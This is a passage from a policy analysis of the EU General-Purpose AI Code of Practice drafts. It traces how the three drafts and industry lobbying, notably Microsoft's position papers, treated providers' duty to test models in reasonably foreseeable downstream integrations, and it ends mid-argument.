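# How far AI model providers must foresee downstream uses: the dispute over the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

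## The law, the drafting process and the question in dispute

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between October 2024 and July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, appointed them to give companies a concrete way to comply with the EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. One argument throughout the drafting was about the products that other firms build on a model. The dispute was over how many of these products a developer must foresee, and which of them it must test, when it tests its model for the risk of large-scale harm.

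### Models, systems and the firms behind them

A travel company's website might have an assistant that answers questions and changes bookings. The assistant is built on a model, which on its own takes in text and returns text. The travel company adds a chat window, written instructions to keep to travel matters, a filter against abusive messages, and a connection to the reservation database so that the model can change bookings. The model and these additions together make up an AI system. The same model might also be used in a tutoring app or a programming tool.

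The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online text of the Act's definitions, has a name for each party. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. The travel company is a downstream provider because it integrates a model into a system. ("Integration" usually refers to both this work and the resulting product.) A model is "general-purpose" if it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and firms can build it into many kinds of product.

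One company can hold both roles. A developer that runs its own chatbot is a downstream provider of its own model, and it knows that integration in detail. It knows less about what a paying customer builds, and perhaps nothing about what a stranger does with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A firm that adapts a model does not automatically take over the developer's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the rules for models, it becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

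### What the Act asks for

Article 55 of the Act places four duties on the provider of a model with systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, placing on the market or use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

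Few companies fall under these duties. The European Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though the threshold is under review. Only a handful of models met it when the first draft of the Code came out, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, Laura Caroli's analysis for CSIS, a Washington think tank.

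Under Article 3(65), a risk must meet three conditions to count as systemic. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. It must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from the provider through downstream providers to the people who use their products.

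In that definition, "reasonably foreseeable" describes effects rather than integrations, and neither Article 3(65) nor Article 55 contains a rule on which integrations a provider should expect.

The nearest thing to such a rule is Article 3(13), on "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. However, it applies only to AI systems and depends on an intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines as the use that a system's provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The travel assistant has such a purpose, but the model underneath it can do many unrelated things and has no purpose nearly so definite. Replacing "system" with "model" in the Act would therefore not be enough to extend the standard to models.

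Both sides of the later dispute could find support in the law. Its recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but create no duties. Recital 97 calls for distinguishing models from AI systems for legal certainty, and the first duty in Article 55 is to evaluate the model. But Article 55 also covers risks from use, and people mostly use models through systems. Recital 110 lists a model's autonomy and access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk, and the downstream provider very often supplies those tools.

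A provider probably cannot foresee an effect that arises only in a certain kind of product without foreseeing that kind of product, so a reading on which integrations never matter is probably too narrow. But foreseeing a kind of product takes much less work than testing every example of it, and the Act leaves open where between the two a provider may stop. Most products would not be relevant. Nothing the travel assistant can do to a booking is a systemic risk, but the same model might pose one if it were connected to software that lets it run commands on other people's computers.

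The legislators did not close this gap when they amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) leaves Articles 3(13), 3(65) and 55 unchanged. Foreseeability does appear in a new ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies, among other cases, where such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the way the system works and adequate safeguards are missing. Here too, the legislators applied the test to systems. For models with systemic risk, the Code is the only detailed guidance on integrations that both providers and the AI Office have accepted.

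### How the experts drafted the Code

EU product laws normally rely on harmonised standards, which are technical rules written by European standards bodies. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. According to Caroli's CSIS analysis, this approach was not available for AI models because AI safety was a young field with few settled practices, and because the duties on models were to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force, much less time than it takes to produce a standard. Article 56 of the Act therefore provides for codes of practice as a stopgap, and it set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the first one.

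The AI Office opened a consultation at the end of July 2024 and received 427 submissions. About 1,000 people attended the first plenary meeting on 30 September. According to CSIS, individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of the participants, industry 21 percent and model providers 4 percent. These shares are a poor measure of influence, because providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. In the early weeks of the process, Caroli predicted that the frankest exchanges would happen in those workshops and that the other meetings might matter less as a result. The special treatment of providers had a legal basis in Article 56, which invites them to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and downstream providers may "support the process".

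The experts worked in four groups, which *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) lists with their chairs and vice-chairs. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright, Matthias Samwald the one on identifying and assessing systemic risk, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical mitigation, and Marietje Schaake the one on governance. Eight vice-chairs assisted them. Questions about what a provider must test belonged mainly to Samwald's group. Unlike a standards committee, the chairs did not need consensus, and they sometimes adopted rules that most participants opposed.

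| Text | Date | Deadline for written comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | |

Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and sent 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Three weeks after that deadline, the chairs issued a second draft of 66 pages, up from 36. In a box in the new draft, the AI Office pointed out that the Act itself defines systemic risk, and suggested that some of the draft's discussion of the term might belong in official guidelines instead. The chairs and the Office had evidently not fully agreed on how much of the law's meaning a code could settle.

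The third draft came about three weeks late. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the chairs planned additional workshops alongside it for civil society and for "downstream industry", the companies whose products were at issue. The final text missed the legal deadline by more than two months. It has three separately authored chapters, and only the safety and security chapter deals with systemic risk.

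### What signing brings

Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. A provider that does not must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, judged the Code adequate for this purpose at the start of August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, the best-known American developer of open-weight models at the time of the drafting, is not on the list.

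The European Commission focuses its enforcement for Signatories on whether they keep to the Code. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, a provider that does not sign has to report its own measures and explain why they suffice, for instance by comparing them with the Code's measures one by one, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code is therefore a point of comparison even for companies that reject it, which gave them a reason to fight over its wording.

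This pull has limits. Adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as Oliver and colleagues noted in the first draft, and a Signatory may withdraw at any time. The original Act also let the Commission declare a code generally valid throughout the Union, which lawyers could read as a way to make it binding in practice on everyone. The 2026 amendment from the Council of the EU removes that power.

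### What the public record leaves out

All the drafts are public, but most of the argument about them is not. Participants answered surveys and polls, spoke in online meetings, and sent written comments through a form on the Commission's Futurium platform, where only participants and observers could take part. The minutes of the provider workshops went to plenary participants. The chairs signed confidentiality declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing.

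Outsiders therefore know the positions only from what participants chose to publish or had to enter in public registers. This probably favours organisations with the staff to write position papers. Outsiders also cannot count how many of the 354 submissions wanted broader or narrower duties. If a phrase disappears between two drafts, they can tell that the chairs changed the text, but seldom who persuaded them.

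### The question in dispute

The duties on providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Enforcement began in August 2026, and the AI Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). The AI Office has also opened a channel for reports from downstream providers.

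Such powers do not by themselves determine what a provider should have examined. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that providers still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. Choosing which integrations to test is the same kind of decision. A provider could test only its own products, add those its customers have told it about, or also test whatever a careful company in its position would expect strangers to build. With each step it has more to test and less direct knowledge of what it is testing. The drafters had to settle whose integrations count, by what standard a provider is deemed to know of them, and who checks the answer.

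## What the first three drafts asked providers to test

All three drafts, from November 2024 to March 2025, dealt with integrations mainly in one short provision titled "Models as part of systems", but almost all of its content changed. The first draft required providers to test their models in the kinds of product they could reasonably foresee. The second limited most of this testing to the provider's own products and required some providers to make their customers test the rest. The third brought other firms' foreseeable products back into the provider's assessment and removed the testing duty on customers.

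All three drafts set out broad commitments, more specific measures under each, and recitals to guide interpretation. Only the labels differ, with the "Sub-Measures" of the first draft corresponding to the "Measures" of the later two. The drafts use "evaluation" to mean an organised test of a model, such as a set of exam-style questions or an experiment to find out how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

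### The first draft: foreseeable products and a worst case

Sub-Measure 10.5 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required that a Signatory's evaluations be able to assess the model's capabilities and limitations in two kinds of system. The first was representative of later products in which the model "is intended to and reasonably foreseeably will be used". The second revealed the model's "maximum potential to pose systemic risks".

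For a model that is good at finding flaws in software, a representative system might be a coding assistant of the kind many firms sell. The worst-case system might be a hacking agent built from the same model, with tools for breaking into computers, software that lets it work through many steps unaided, and no safeguards. Tests in the coding assistant would show how much risk comes from ordinary products, while tests in the hacking agent would show how much damage the model could do if someone set out to cause it, whether or not any firm planned to sell such an agent.

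To choose a representative system, a provider must have some idea of what other firms will build. It can construct the worst case from knowledge of its own model and of attackers' methods, and it can hire experts on those methods. The difficulty of foreseeing downstream uses therefore affected only half of the Sub-Measure. But testing only the worst case would not have been enough, because the first draft's list of risks also included large-scale discrimination. That can result from how a model behaves in everyday use, which a test of the model as a hacking agent would reveal little about.

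The wording limited the work somewhat. Test systems had to be "representative" of later products, so a few well-chosen ones could stand in for thousands of customers. Providers also had to consider only products in which the model foreseeably "will" be used, which covers fewer products than "could" would. The "and" between "intended to" and "reasonably foreseeably" is harder to interpret. Read literally, it would exclude every product that a provider foresaw but did not intend. That reading is probably wrong, because a provider foresees nearly all the uses it intends, so the reference to foreseeability would add almost nothing. But a company that wanted the smallest possible duty could have defended it.

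The drafters gave their reasoning in recital (d) of Section III. They wrote that the rules "generally refer to" models and not AI systems, but that some risks are "often best identified ..." by considering how someone could deploy the model in a system. They added that providers with AI systems of their own "will" take those systems into account. The recital is therefore firmer about a provider's own products than about anyone else's, a distinction that Sub-Measure 10.5 does not make.

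The drafters knew that the Sub-Measure would be harder for some providers than for others, and beneath it they asked how it could "be facilitated" for Signatories that release open-source models or supply business customers. A company that sells to businesses can at least ask each customer what it is building, but one that publishes its model for download may have nobody to ask. The drafters did not ask whether either kind of provider should be exempt. In a box at the start of the rules on systemic risk, they also invited suggestions for adapting the measures to different "business models and deployment strategies".

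The first draft also required providers to look for risks after release. They had to revisit their risk assessments at least every six months while a model was in use (Sub-Measure 11.3) and monitor the model for systemic risks in the meantime (Sub-Measure 11.4). For open-weight models, the drafters suggested that providers might check whether users kept to the licence, look for evidence of real-world use, or study scientific analyses of the model. They also left open how to monitor a published model "without major side effects for the downstream users". Through monitoring, a provider could still catch a dangerous product it had failed to foresee, but only if it had some way to observe that product.

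### The second draft: own products and licence terms

The drafters answered their question about open-source and business-to-business providers five weeks later, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024). Measure 10.5 starts with a general requirement that evaluations be able to assess a model "when integrated into an AI system". It no longer mentions reasonably foreseeable use or the system that reveals the model's maximum potential for risk. The measure's other requirements depend on the provider's business.

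A Signatory that planned to use the model in its own system had to evaluate it with that system in mind, for example by testing it with the same kind of scaffolding (software that lets a model plan, use tools and work in many steps). The duty applied only "when relevant to the risk being assessed". If the deployment environment later changed "in a major way", the Signatory had to repeat some or all of the evaluation. This rule required very little foresight, because a company knows its own plans.

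A different rule applied to Signatories that built no systems themselves and only licensed the model to businesses or released it openly. They had to "enforce their licensing terms" so that each licensee evaluated the model in a system representative of the one it planned to use. This solved the knowledge problem by moving the test to the licensee, which knows what it is building.

That work could have been considerable, because the licensee's evaluation had to meet the same "standard of rigour" as the Signatory's own. Under Measure 10.3 of the second draft, Signatories would aim for the quality of scientific peer review. For the most severe risks, they would want reviewers to examine the key results as thoroughly as a submission to a major machine-learning conference. The drafters softened the demand on licensees by allowing for their resources and letting the Signatory supply information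 and tools.

However, the drafters did not repeat the limit to relevant risks that they had set for Signatories with their own systems. Read literally, Measure 10.5 would have required a travel company that bought its model from a pure licensor to run rigorous tests on its harmless booking assistant. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this, and the draft's general principle of proportionality would have weighed against this reading. But a small firm that read only this measure would have had reason to worry.

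In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, Laura Caroli singled out this clause as one that should not be in the Code. She argued that the Act gives downstream providers only an information-sharing role, so the clause seemed to create a "de facto new obligation" for them. Her argument is strong, because only Signatories accept the Code and the licence would have imposed the Code's duties on companies that had never signed it. The licence would also have been hard to enforce against people who download an open-weight model without identifying themselves.

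The rule also had a gap for developers that run their own chatbot and sell access to the model behind it. The licence clause did not cover them, because it applied only to Signatories that did not use or integrate the model in any AI system. The rule on planned systems covered them, but only for their own products. If a business customer built a hacking agent on the model, Measure 10.5 specifically required the developer to test its chatbot, but did not specifically require either company to test the agent. A company that only licensed its model could also have avoided the licence clause by launching one minor product.

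Other measures filled part of this gap. Measure 10.6 required evaluations to match the model's "expected usage context", though its examples concern languages and images rather than customers' products. Measure 10.4, on elicitation, probably mattered more. Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full abilities, and without it they may underestimate the model. Signatories had to match "the realistic elicitation capabilities of potential misuse actors", and their methods could include tools, scaffolding and the removal of safeguards. A developer whose model was good at finding software flaws would probably have had to test something like the hacking agent under this measure alone, since criminals could build one.

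Elicitation thus served much of the purpose that the worst-case system had served in the first draft. The standard was somewhat lower, because it now depended on what attackers could realistically achieve rather than on the model's maximum potential. But throughout the second draft, the drafters also proposed key performance indicators (KPIs), numerical targets for tracking a Signatory's work. The elicitation target for the most severe risks was 75 percent of the engineering hours that the company spent on its largest non-safety project, and for lower risks it was 33 percent.

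Measure 10.12 also required Signatories to monitor their models after release, at least for the most severe systemic risks, and to set up "contractual, technical, or other mechanisms" for gathering information on how others integrated and used them. The drafters suggested anonymous reporting channels, searches of software repositories and known malware, and, for models that a provider runs on its own computers, light logging of use. If these methods did not provide enough information, Signatories had to use and enforce licence agreements requiring downstream deployers and users to share "key evidence about systemic risks". Signatories could let private individuals choose whether to take part.

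One KPI for this duty was that 50 percent of licensees should report "actionable evidence" for the highest risk tiers. This target is odd because most licensees of a general-purpose model make harmless products, and it is hard to see what evidence of large-scale danger half of all licensees could supply. A provider could have met it most easily by selling to few customers or accepting reports of little value. The drafters described all the KPIs as preliminary and invited comments.

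Compared with the first draft, a provider had fewer kinds of product to test but more responsibility for what other companies did. This removed most of the uncertainty about other companies' integrations for a firm with its own products. A firm that only published or licensed its model still faced uncertainty, because it now had to answer for tests it did not run, in products it might never see. That burden was hard to reconcile with the drafters' leniency toward open-source providers elsewhere. For example, they wanted large companies to spend 10 percent of their research hours on exploratory safety research, but set the target at zero for providers that released only open-source models.

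The drafters explained these changes only in outline. They attributed most of the changes to the second draft's Commitment 10, which contains all the measures on evaluation and monitoring, to requests for clearer definitions of terms such as "scientific rigour". They also said they had considered deployment contexts, including "what methods are appropriate for open-source releases", and had tried to reduce the burden on small companies. They gave no reason for removing the foreseeability phrase and did not discuss the licence clause. One of the draft's criteria for choosing which risks to list does reflect a related idea, that a provider could meaningfully assess the risk at its own level.

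The omissions in this draft were not necessarily all deliberate. In their opening statement, the chairs warned that they had little time between receiving comments and publishing, and had concentrated on clarifications and detail. They expected significant changes before the third draft. They also kept the recital on models and systems almost unchanged, so in principle they still held that some risks are best judged by considering how others might integrate the model.

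### The third draft: foreseeable integrations return

The chairs received 336 written submissions on the second draft. They published their revision in March 2025 as the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025), and the European Commission posted the draft's safety and security section separately. The provision on models as part of systems became Measure II.4.7.

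Its first paragraph restores foreseeability by requiring Signatories to ensure that their evaluations "take into account reasonably foreseeable integrations of the model into an AI system". This applies to every Signatory, whether it has its own products, sells to businesses or publishes its model openly, and it covers integrations by any firm. The paragraph also drops the first draft's "and", so a provider can no longer argue that it need consider only the products it intends. A developer with both a chatbot and business customers would have to consider the customers' products too, including the hacking agent if a careful developer would expect one.

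In other respects the duty is weaker than in November. The first draft required evaluations that could assess a model in a representative system. The requirement to "take into account" an integration is looser. A provider could perhaps meet it by giving the model similar tools in a general test, or by showing that a harder test already covers the danger. The duty also applies only "as necessary" for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and "as appropriate" to the particular risk. These conditions keep the travel assistant out of the tests, but they also give a provider considerable room to decide that it need not consider a more worrying product.

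The drafters also did not explain how to tell whether an integration is reasonably foreseeable. None of the 33 entries in the third draft's glossary defines "reasonably foreseeable" or "integration". The drafters did not bring back the first draft's idea of a representative system, which would at least have suggested a method of sampling. A provider might group products by the tools and freedom they give the model, by industry, or by number of users, and each method could produce a different set of tests.

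The second paragraph of Measure II.4.7 keeps the more detailed rule on a Signatory's own systems. If a Signatory plans to sell or use a system built on its model, its evaluations must take into account the context in which people will use that system, where this is relevant to the risk. The paragraph also keeps the suggestion to test with the same kind of scaffolding or tools as that system.

The third paragraph replaces the licence clause. It applies only if a Signatory meets four conditions: it does not use or integrate the model itself, it makes the model available on the market, it lacks enough information from other sources about the systems built on the model to run rigorous evaluations, and it therefore cannot assess and mitigate the systemic risks effectively. The Signatory must then use "best efforts to cooperate with licensees and downstream providers" to obtain the relevant information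 and act on it. What counts as best efforts depends on its release strategy, its business model and, for small companies, its size. It can also ask the AI Office for help.

This reverses the arrangement in the second draft. Customers now give information to the provider, which does the testing. Customers have no duty to evaluate anything, and they may refuse to answer, because only the provider must make "best efforts to cooperate". The measure has no rule for cases where most customers refuse or the provider does not know who they are. Presumably the general duty in the first paragraph still applies, and the provider must rely on what it can work out itself.

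The fourth paragraph covers products that appear or change after release. The Signatory must reassess the risk as necessary if the way AI systems built on the model reach the market, or the context in which they are used, changes materially from what the original assessment covered. In the second draft, the equivalent sentence came right after the rule about a Signatory's own systems and read most naturally as part of it. The third draft refers to "the AI systems that integrate" the model, without limiting them to the Signatory's. A new class of products made entirely by other companies could therefore require a provider to reassess the risk.

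A new Measure II.3.2 also relies on foreseeability. It requires a Signatory to write out at least one scenario for each systemic risk, showing how the model could lead to the harm. These scenarios must reflect "reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses", whether the misuse is negligent, reckless or deliberate. The drafters thus applied the AI Act's standard for systems to models, without a stated purpose against which to judge what is foreseeable. The scenarios still give Measure II.4.7 some structure. A provider that has described how criminals might automate attacks with its model can hardly claim that it could not foresee an integration that lets the model attack computers.

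The elicitation rule changed in the same direction. Measure II.4.6 requires testers to look for "the upper limit of current and reasonably foreseeable capabilities", and so to allow for improvements that others may find after release. Like the second draft, it ties the effort to what realistic attackers can do. The drafters stressed this limit in their notes, pointing out that some people who might misuse a model could not bring out its full abilities.

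The third draft also rewrote the recital. Under recital (b), the safety section "only applies" to providers of models and not to AI systems, but the assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the architecture and software into which someone may integrate the model and the computing resources available when it runs. The earlier recitals had said only that some risks are often best judged this way. The new one adds a technical reason: these factors affect both the model's capabilities and its safeguards. The same model can do more with better tools and more computing time, and a safeguard that works in one product may be missing from another. The final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), keeps the phrase "as reasonably foreseeable".

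The drafters gave providers some protection when other firms changed a model. During development, a Signatory had to assess risks from training that it did itself or that others did "on its behalf". In proposed recital material, the drafters explained that this phrase was not meant to cover independent downstream providers. If a customer retrained the model for its own purposes, that training would not count as part of the Signatory's development work. The Signatory might still have to consider the resulting product as a foreseeable integration.

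The drafters included these judgments in the Model Report, the document in which a Signatory explains its risk assessment of a model, so that the AI Office could check them. Under Measure II.8.3, a Signatory must describe how it took information about AI systems into account "for each model evaluation performed", and why this was appropriate for the risk in question. This is useful because it puts the provider's reasoning on record, where an official can question it. It is less useful for finding what the provider overlooked, because the measure does not require a list of the integrations that the provider considered and rejected. The AI Office would have to notice any omissions itself.

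The record also matters later, because Measure II.8.7 may require a new version of the Model Report if people's use of the model changes materially from what the Signatory had "foreseen" in the original assessment. A Signatory that foresaw only a narrow set of uses would have less to test at first, but would be more likely to have to update its report when other uses appeared.

Measure II.4.14 of the third draft lets Signatories choose how to monitor a model after release, and licence agreements and logging are now among the options. If the chosen methods do not provide enough information, a Signatory must use best efforts to obtain it from licensees, downstream providers or end users. This applies even to companies that have products of their own, unlike the cooperation rule in Measure II.4.7. The drafters also dropped the second draft's requirement that open-source providers continue to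 monitor a model after withdrawing it, because this "seemed hard to implement" for open-weight models in particular.

The draft dropped all the KPIs. The drafters called the monitoring targets "inflexible and vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet a target without achieving the target's purpose. The target of 50 percent of licensees was a good example. Without it, the draft set no figure for how much a provider must learn about its customers' products or how many of those products it must consider.

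The drafters published only one sentence explaining Measure II.4.7. They wrote that the "main change" was that they no longer made "information collection through licensing" mandatory and preferred to give Signatories "flexible options". This describes the change to Measure 10.12 of the second draft better than the change to Measure 10.5, under which the licence had obliged customers to run tests. The drafters did not comment on dropping that testing duty or on bringing back reasonably foreseeable integrations.

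The drafters may have thought that the second draft's opening words already covered any integration and added the new phrase only to make this clearer. Or they may have wanted to close the gap for developers that have both their own products and business customers. The published notes do not show which explanation is correct. In either case, the third draft covers more integrations than the second and prescribes less about how to examine them.

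### The three drafts side by side

| | First draft, Sub-Measure 10.5 | Second draft, Measure 10.5 | Third draft, Measure II.4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose integrations count | Any firm's, through a representative system, plus a worst-case test system | The Signatory's own; licensees' if the Signatory builds no systems itself | Any firm's, with a more detailed rule for the Signatory's own |
| Test of knowledge | Uses that the provider intends and can reasonably foresee | Systems that the Signatory or its licensee plans | Integrations that are reasonably foreseeable |
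| Who tests | The provider | The Signatory for its own systems; the licensee for its own if the licence clause applies | The Signatory, if necessary with information from licensees and downstream providers |
| What open-weight providers must do | Run the same tests as everyone else, by methods that the drafters left open | If they build no systems themselves, enforce licence terms that make licensees test | Take foreseeable integrations into account; if they build no systems and lack the information to assess risks, use best efforts to obtain it |

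## The industry case for limiting duties to the model itself

Several large companies and trade associations wanted providers to test only the model and to leave each integration to the company that builds it. They argued that the Act assigns duties for AI systems to the companies that supply those systems, that possible integrations are too numerous to test, and that the Act's rules for high-risk systems already cover the risks of finished products. The first argument was strong against the second draft but much weaker against the third. The other two are only partly right.

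### Microsoft's papers and the trade associations

The most detailed public version of this case is in two papers from the German parliament's lobby register, where lobbyists must publish the main position papers they send to parliament or the federal government. Neither paper names its author in the text, but the register entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), lists Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, as the filer of both. Microsoft sent the first, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025, and the second, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, on 8 April.

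Both dates fall after the deadline for written comments on that draft. The papers were therefore part of lobbying a national government rather than formal submissions to the chairs, though Microsoft may have sent the chairs the same points. It made sense to send them to the ministry because Germany has a seat on the AI Board, which later helped judge whether the Code was adequate.

Microsoft was interested in this question before the Code existed. It registered its lobbying on the AI Act in June 2024, and one aim listed in its Lobbyregister entry is a sensible division of responsibilities between the providers of "foundation models" (an earlier name for general-purpose models), the providers of AI systems and the companies that use them. Microsoft develops models and also sells many products that contain them, so it would have done some of the work it wanted the Code to leave to system providers.

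Google's German subsidiary filed a shorter paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, under the Lobbyregister entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). Most of it concerns copyright, trade secrets and reporting. Google also asked that the Code's list of risks include only those that providers can effectively mitigate "at the model level". That would limit which risks a provider must consider, but Google did not comment in the paper on which products a provider must consider.

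Among the associations, eco, which represents the German internet industry and has about 1,000 member companies, came closest to Microsoft's position. In its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), eco objected that the draft made model providers responsible for reducing risks even though many of these arise only at system level. Others were less specific. SP ČR (2025), the Czech industry confederation, said that the Code "should not exceed AI Act's provisions". In *Risks to Europe’s Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the German industry federation BDI complained about costly reporting and compliance, especially for industrial uses of AI. Twelve digital associations also objected to the reporting duties and, in an open letter, called the third draft an encouraging but insufficient step, according to Agence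 Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

Microsoft's register profile, Lobbyregister's *Microsoft Deutschland GmbH* (2025), lists 50 memberships, including eco and the digital association Bitkom, and states that the company helps write its associations' position papers. Agreement between Microsoft and eco is therefore poor evidence that two independent organisations reached the same view, though this does not weaken their arguments.

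The associations' members also include both model providers and their customers. One of eco's main worries was that a company might take on a provider's duties by fine-tuning someone else's model (training it further for a special purpose). If such a company also sells the finished product, it gains little from a rule that leaves system risks to the system provider.

### The argument from the Act's scope

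The Act regulates models and AI systems in separate chapters, with a responsible company for each. A model's provider must give downstream providers the documentation they need to integrate the model properly and meet their own obligations. On the industry reading, the legislators divided the work so that the model's provider finds out what the model can do and passes the information on, and the travel company uses it to judge its booking assistant.

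Microsoft wanted the Code to follow that division strictly. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, it asked the drafters to limit evaluation and mitigation to practices that a provider can perform "exclusively at the model layer", and to explain how this work should fit with system-level assessment. Two months later it asked that providers not have to "conduct, mandate, or report on system-level evaluations". Under its proposal, providers could offer tools and good practices to their customers, and information about the systems around a model would serve only as an optional indicator in managing risk.

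The same reasoning led Microsoft to oppose broad monitoring after release. In February it proposed that model providers receive reports from system providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system), investigate them and act where appropriate. It warned that closer monitoring would raise privacy problems and could conflict with the requirements of "highly regulated global customers". A bank or hospital, for example, may forbid its software suppliers from looking at what its staff type. The third draft partly addressed this difficulty by letting Signatories choose their methods. Microsoft still objected in April that Measure II.4.14 obliged Signatories to look for breaches of use restrictions and to monitor their own AI systems.

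eco put the argument in democratic terms. The Act was already an agreed balance between competing interests, and anyone who wanted to add to it should go through the legislative procedure. Google complained that the second draft contained ideas that legislators had "debated and rejected", without applying this to integrations in particular. The complaint carries some weight because of how the experts wrote the Code. Nobody had elected the chairs, they did not need consensus, and companies that refused to sign would still face comparison with the result.

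How far the industry argument applies depends on what each draft required. The second draft's licence clause made companies test their products, which is a duty on systems. Laura Caroli objected to the clause in her CSIS analysis on much the same ground as industry, although she also supported binding European rules and defended some of the draft's other demands on providers. For downstream products, the third draft required only that providers take likely ones into account when testing a model. That is still model testing, just as a manufacturer that tests lift cables under the loads lifts foreseeably carry is still testing cables. Article 55 of the Act covers risks from a model's use as well as from its development.

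Microsoft's April wording did not fully reflect the change in the third draft, which no longer made providers "mandate" tests by their customers. The draft still required providers to evaluate models with foreseeable integrations in mind and to report how they had done so. The legal question is harder for these duties because the Act does not define a model evaluation, so it does not settle whether testing a model with a customer's likely tools is a test of the model or of a system. But a reading that excluded all such tests would be hard to reconcile with Recital 110, which lists access to tools among the factors that influence systemic risk.

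The software industry softened its complaint about scope once the final Code appeared. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, praised the Code's "better alignment with the scope of the AI Act" (BSA, 2025). The final text still refers to reasonably foreseeable system architecture, so the alliance evidently did not consider every reference to systems a reason to reject the Code.

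### What Microsoft asked the drafters to remove

In February, Microsoft asked the drafters to delete provisions that it said made providers evaluate a model for "all existing and future system-level deployment scenarios" relevant to a risk. Measure 10.5 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* did not require that, and it does not contain the word "all". "Future" and "relevant" both come from the sentence about Signatories that planned to integrate the model themselves, who were to consider "this future deployment situation". The licence clause covered other companies' products, but the licensee would have tested those.

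Microsoft could point to the measure's opening sentence, which required evaluations to be able to assess a model "when integrated into an AI system" without limiting whose system. A cautious lawyer might have read it broadly. Even a duty confined to Microsoft's own plans could have required a great deal of testing, because the company has so many products. Still, Microsoft's paper combined a general sentence with a specific one and described a duty larger than either. The description fits the third draft somewhat better, since that draft covered any company's integrations, but only the reasonably foreseeable ones and only as necessary.

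In its April paper, under the heading of model-level and system-level risk, Microsoft asked the drafters to "Remove Measure II.11.1". In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that measure requires a Signatory to bring in independent external assessors before it releases a model, unless the model is about as safe as one already on the market. It contains no rule on integrations. Earlier in the same paper, Microsoft had described II.11.1 as a measure on external assessment and had asked the drafters only to make it optional.

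Microsoft probably meant Measure II.4.7, "Models as part of systems". The complaint beside the request is about covering "system-level deployment scenarios", the subject of II.4.7, and closely follows Microsoft's February objection to the equivalent provision. The paper never cites II.4.7 by number, which would be strange if Microsoft had no objection to it. If Microsoft had wanted II.11.1 deleted, it would also have had no reason to propose detailed conditions for the measure's voluntary use on the page before. The register contains no correction, so this remains an inference. An official who followed the paper literally would have asked to end mandatory external assessment before release and left the duty on integrations untouched.

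### Too many integrations to test

eco argued that providers have an "inherent inability" to foresee every potential use case. It made the point about harmful manipulation, but it applies to any risk that depends on the product, and a little arithmetic makes it stronger.

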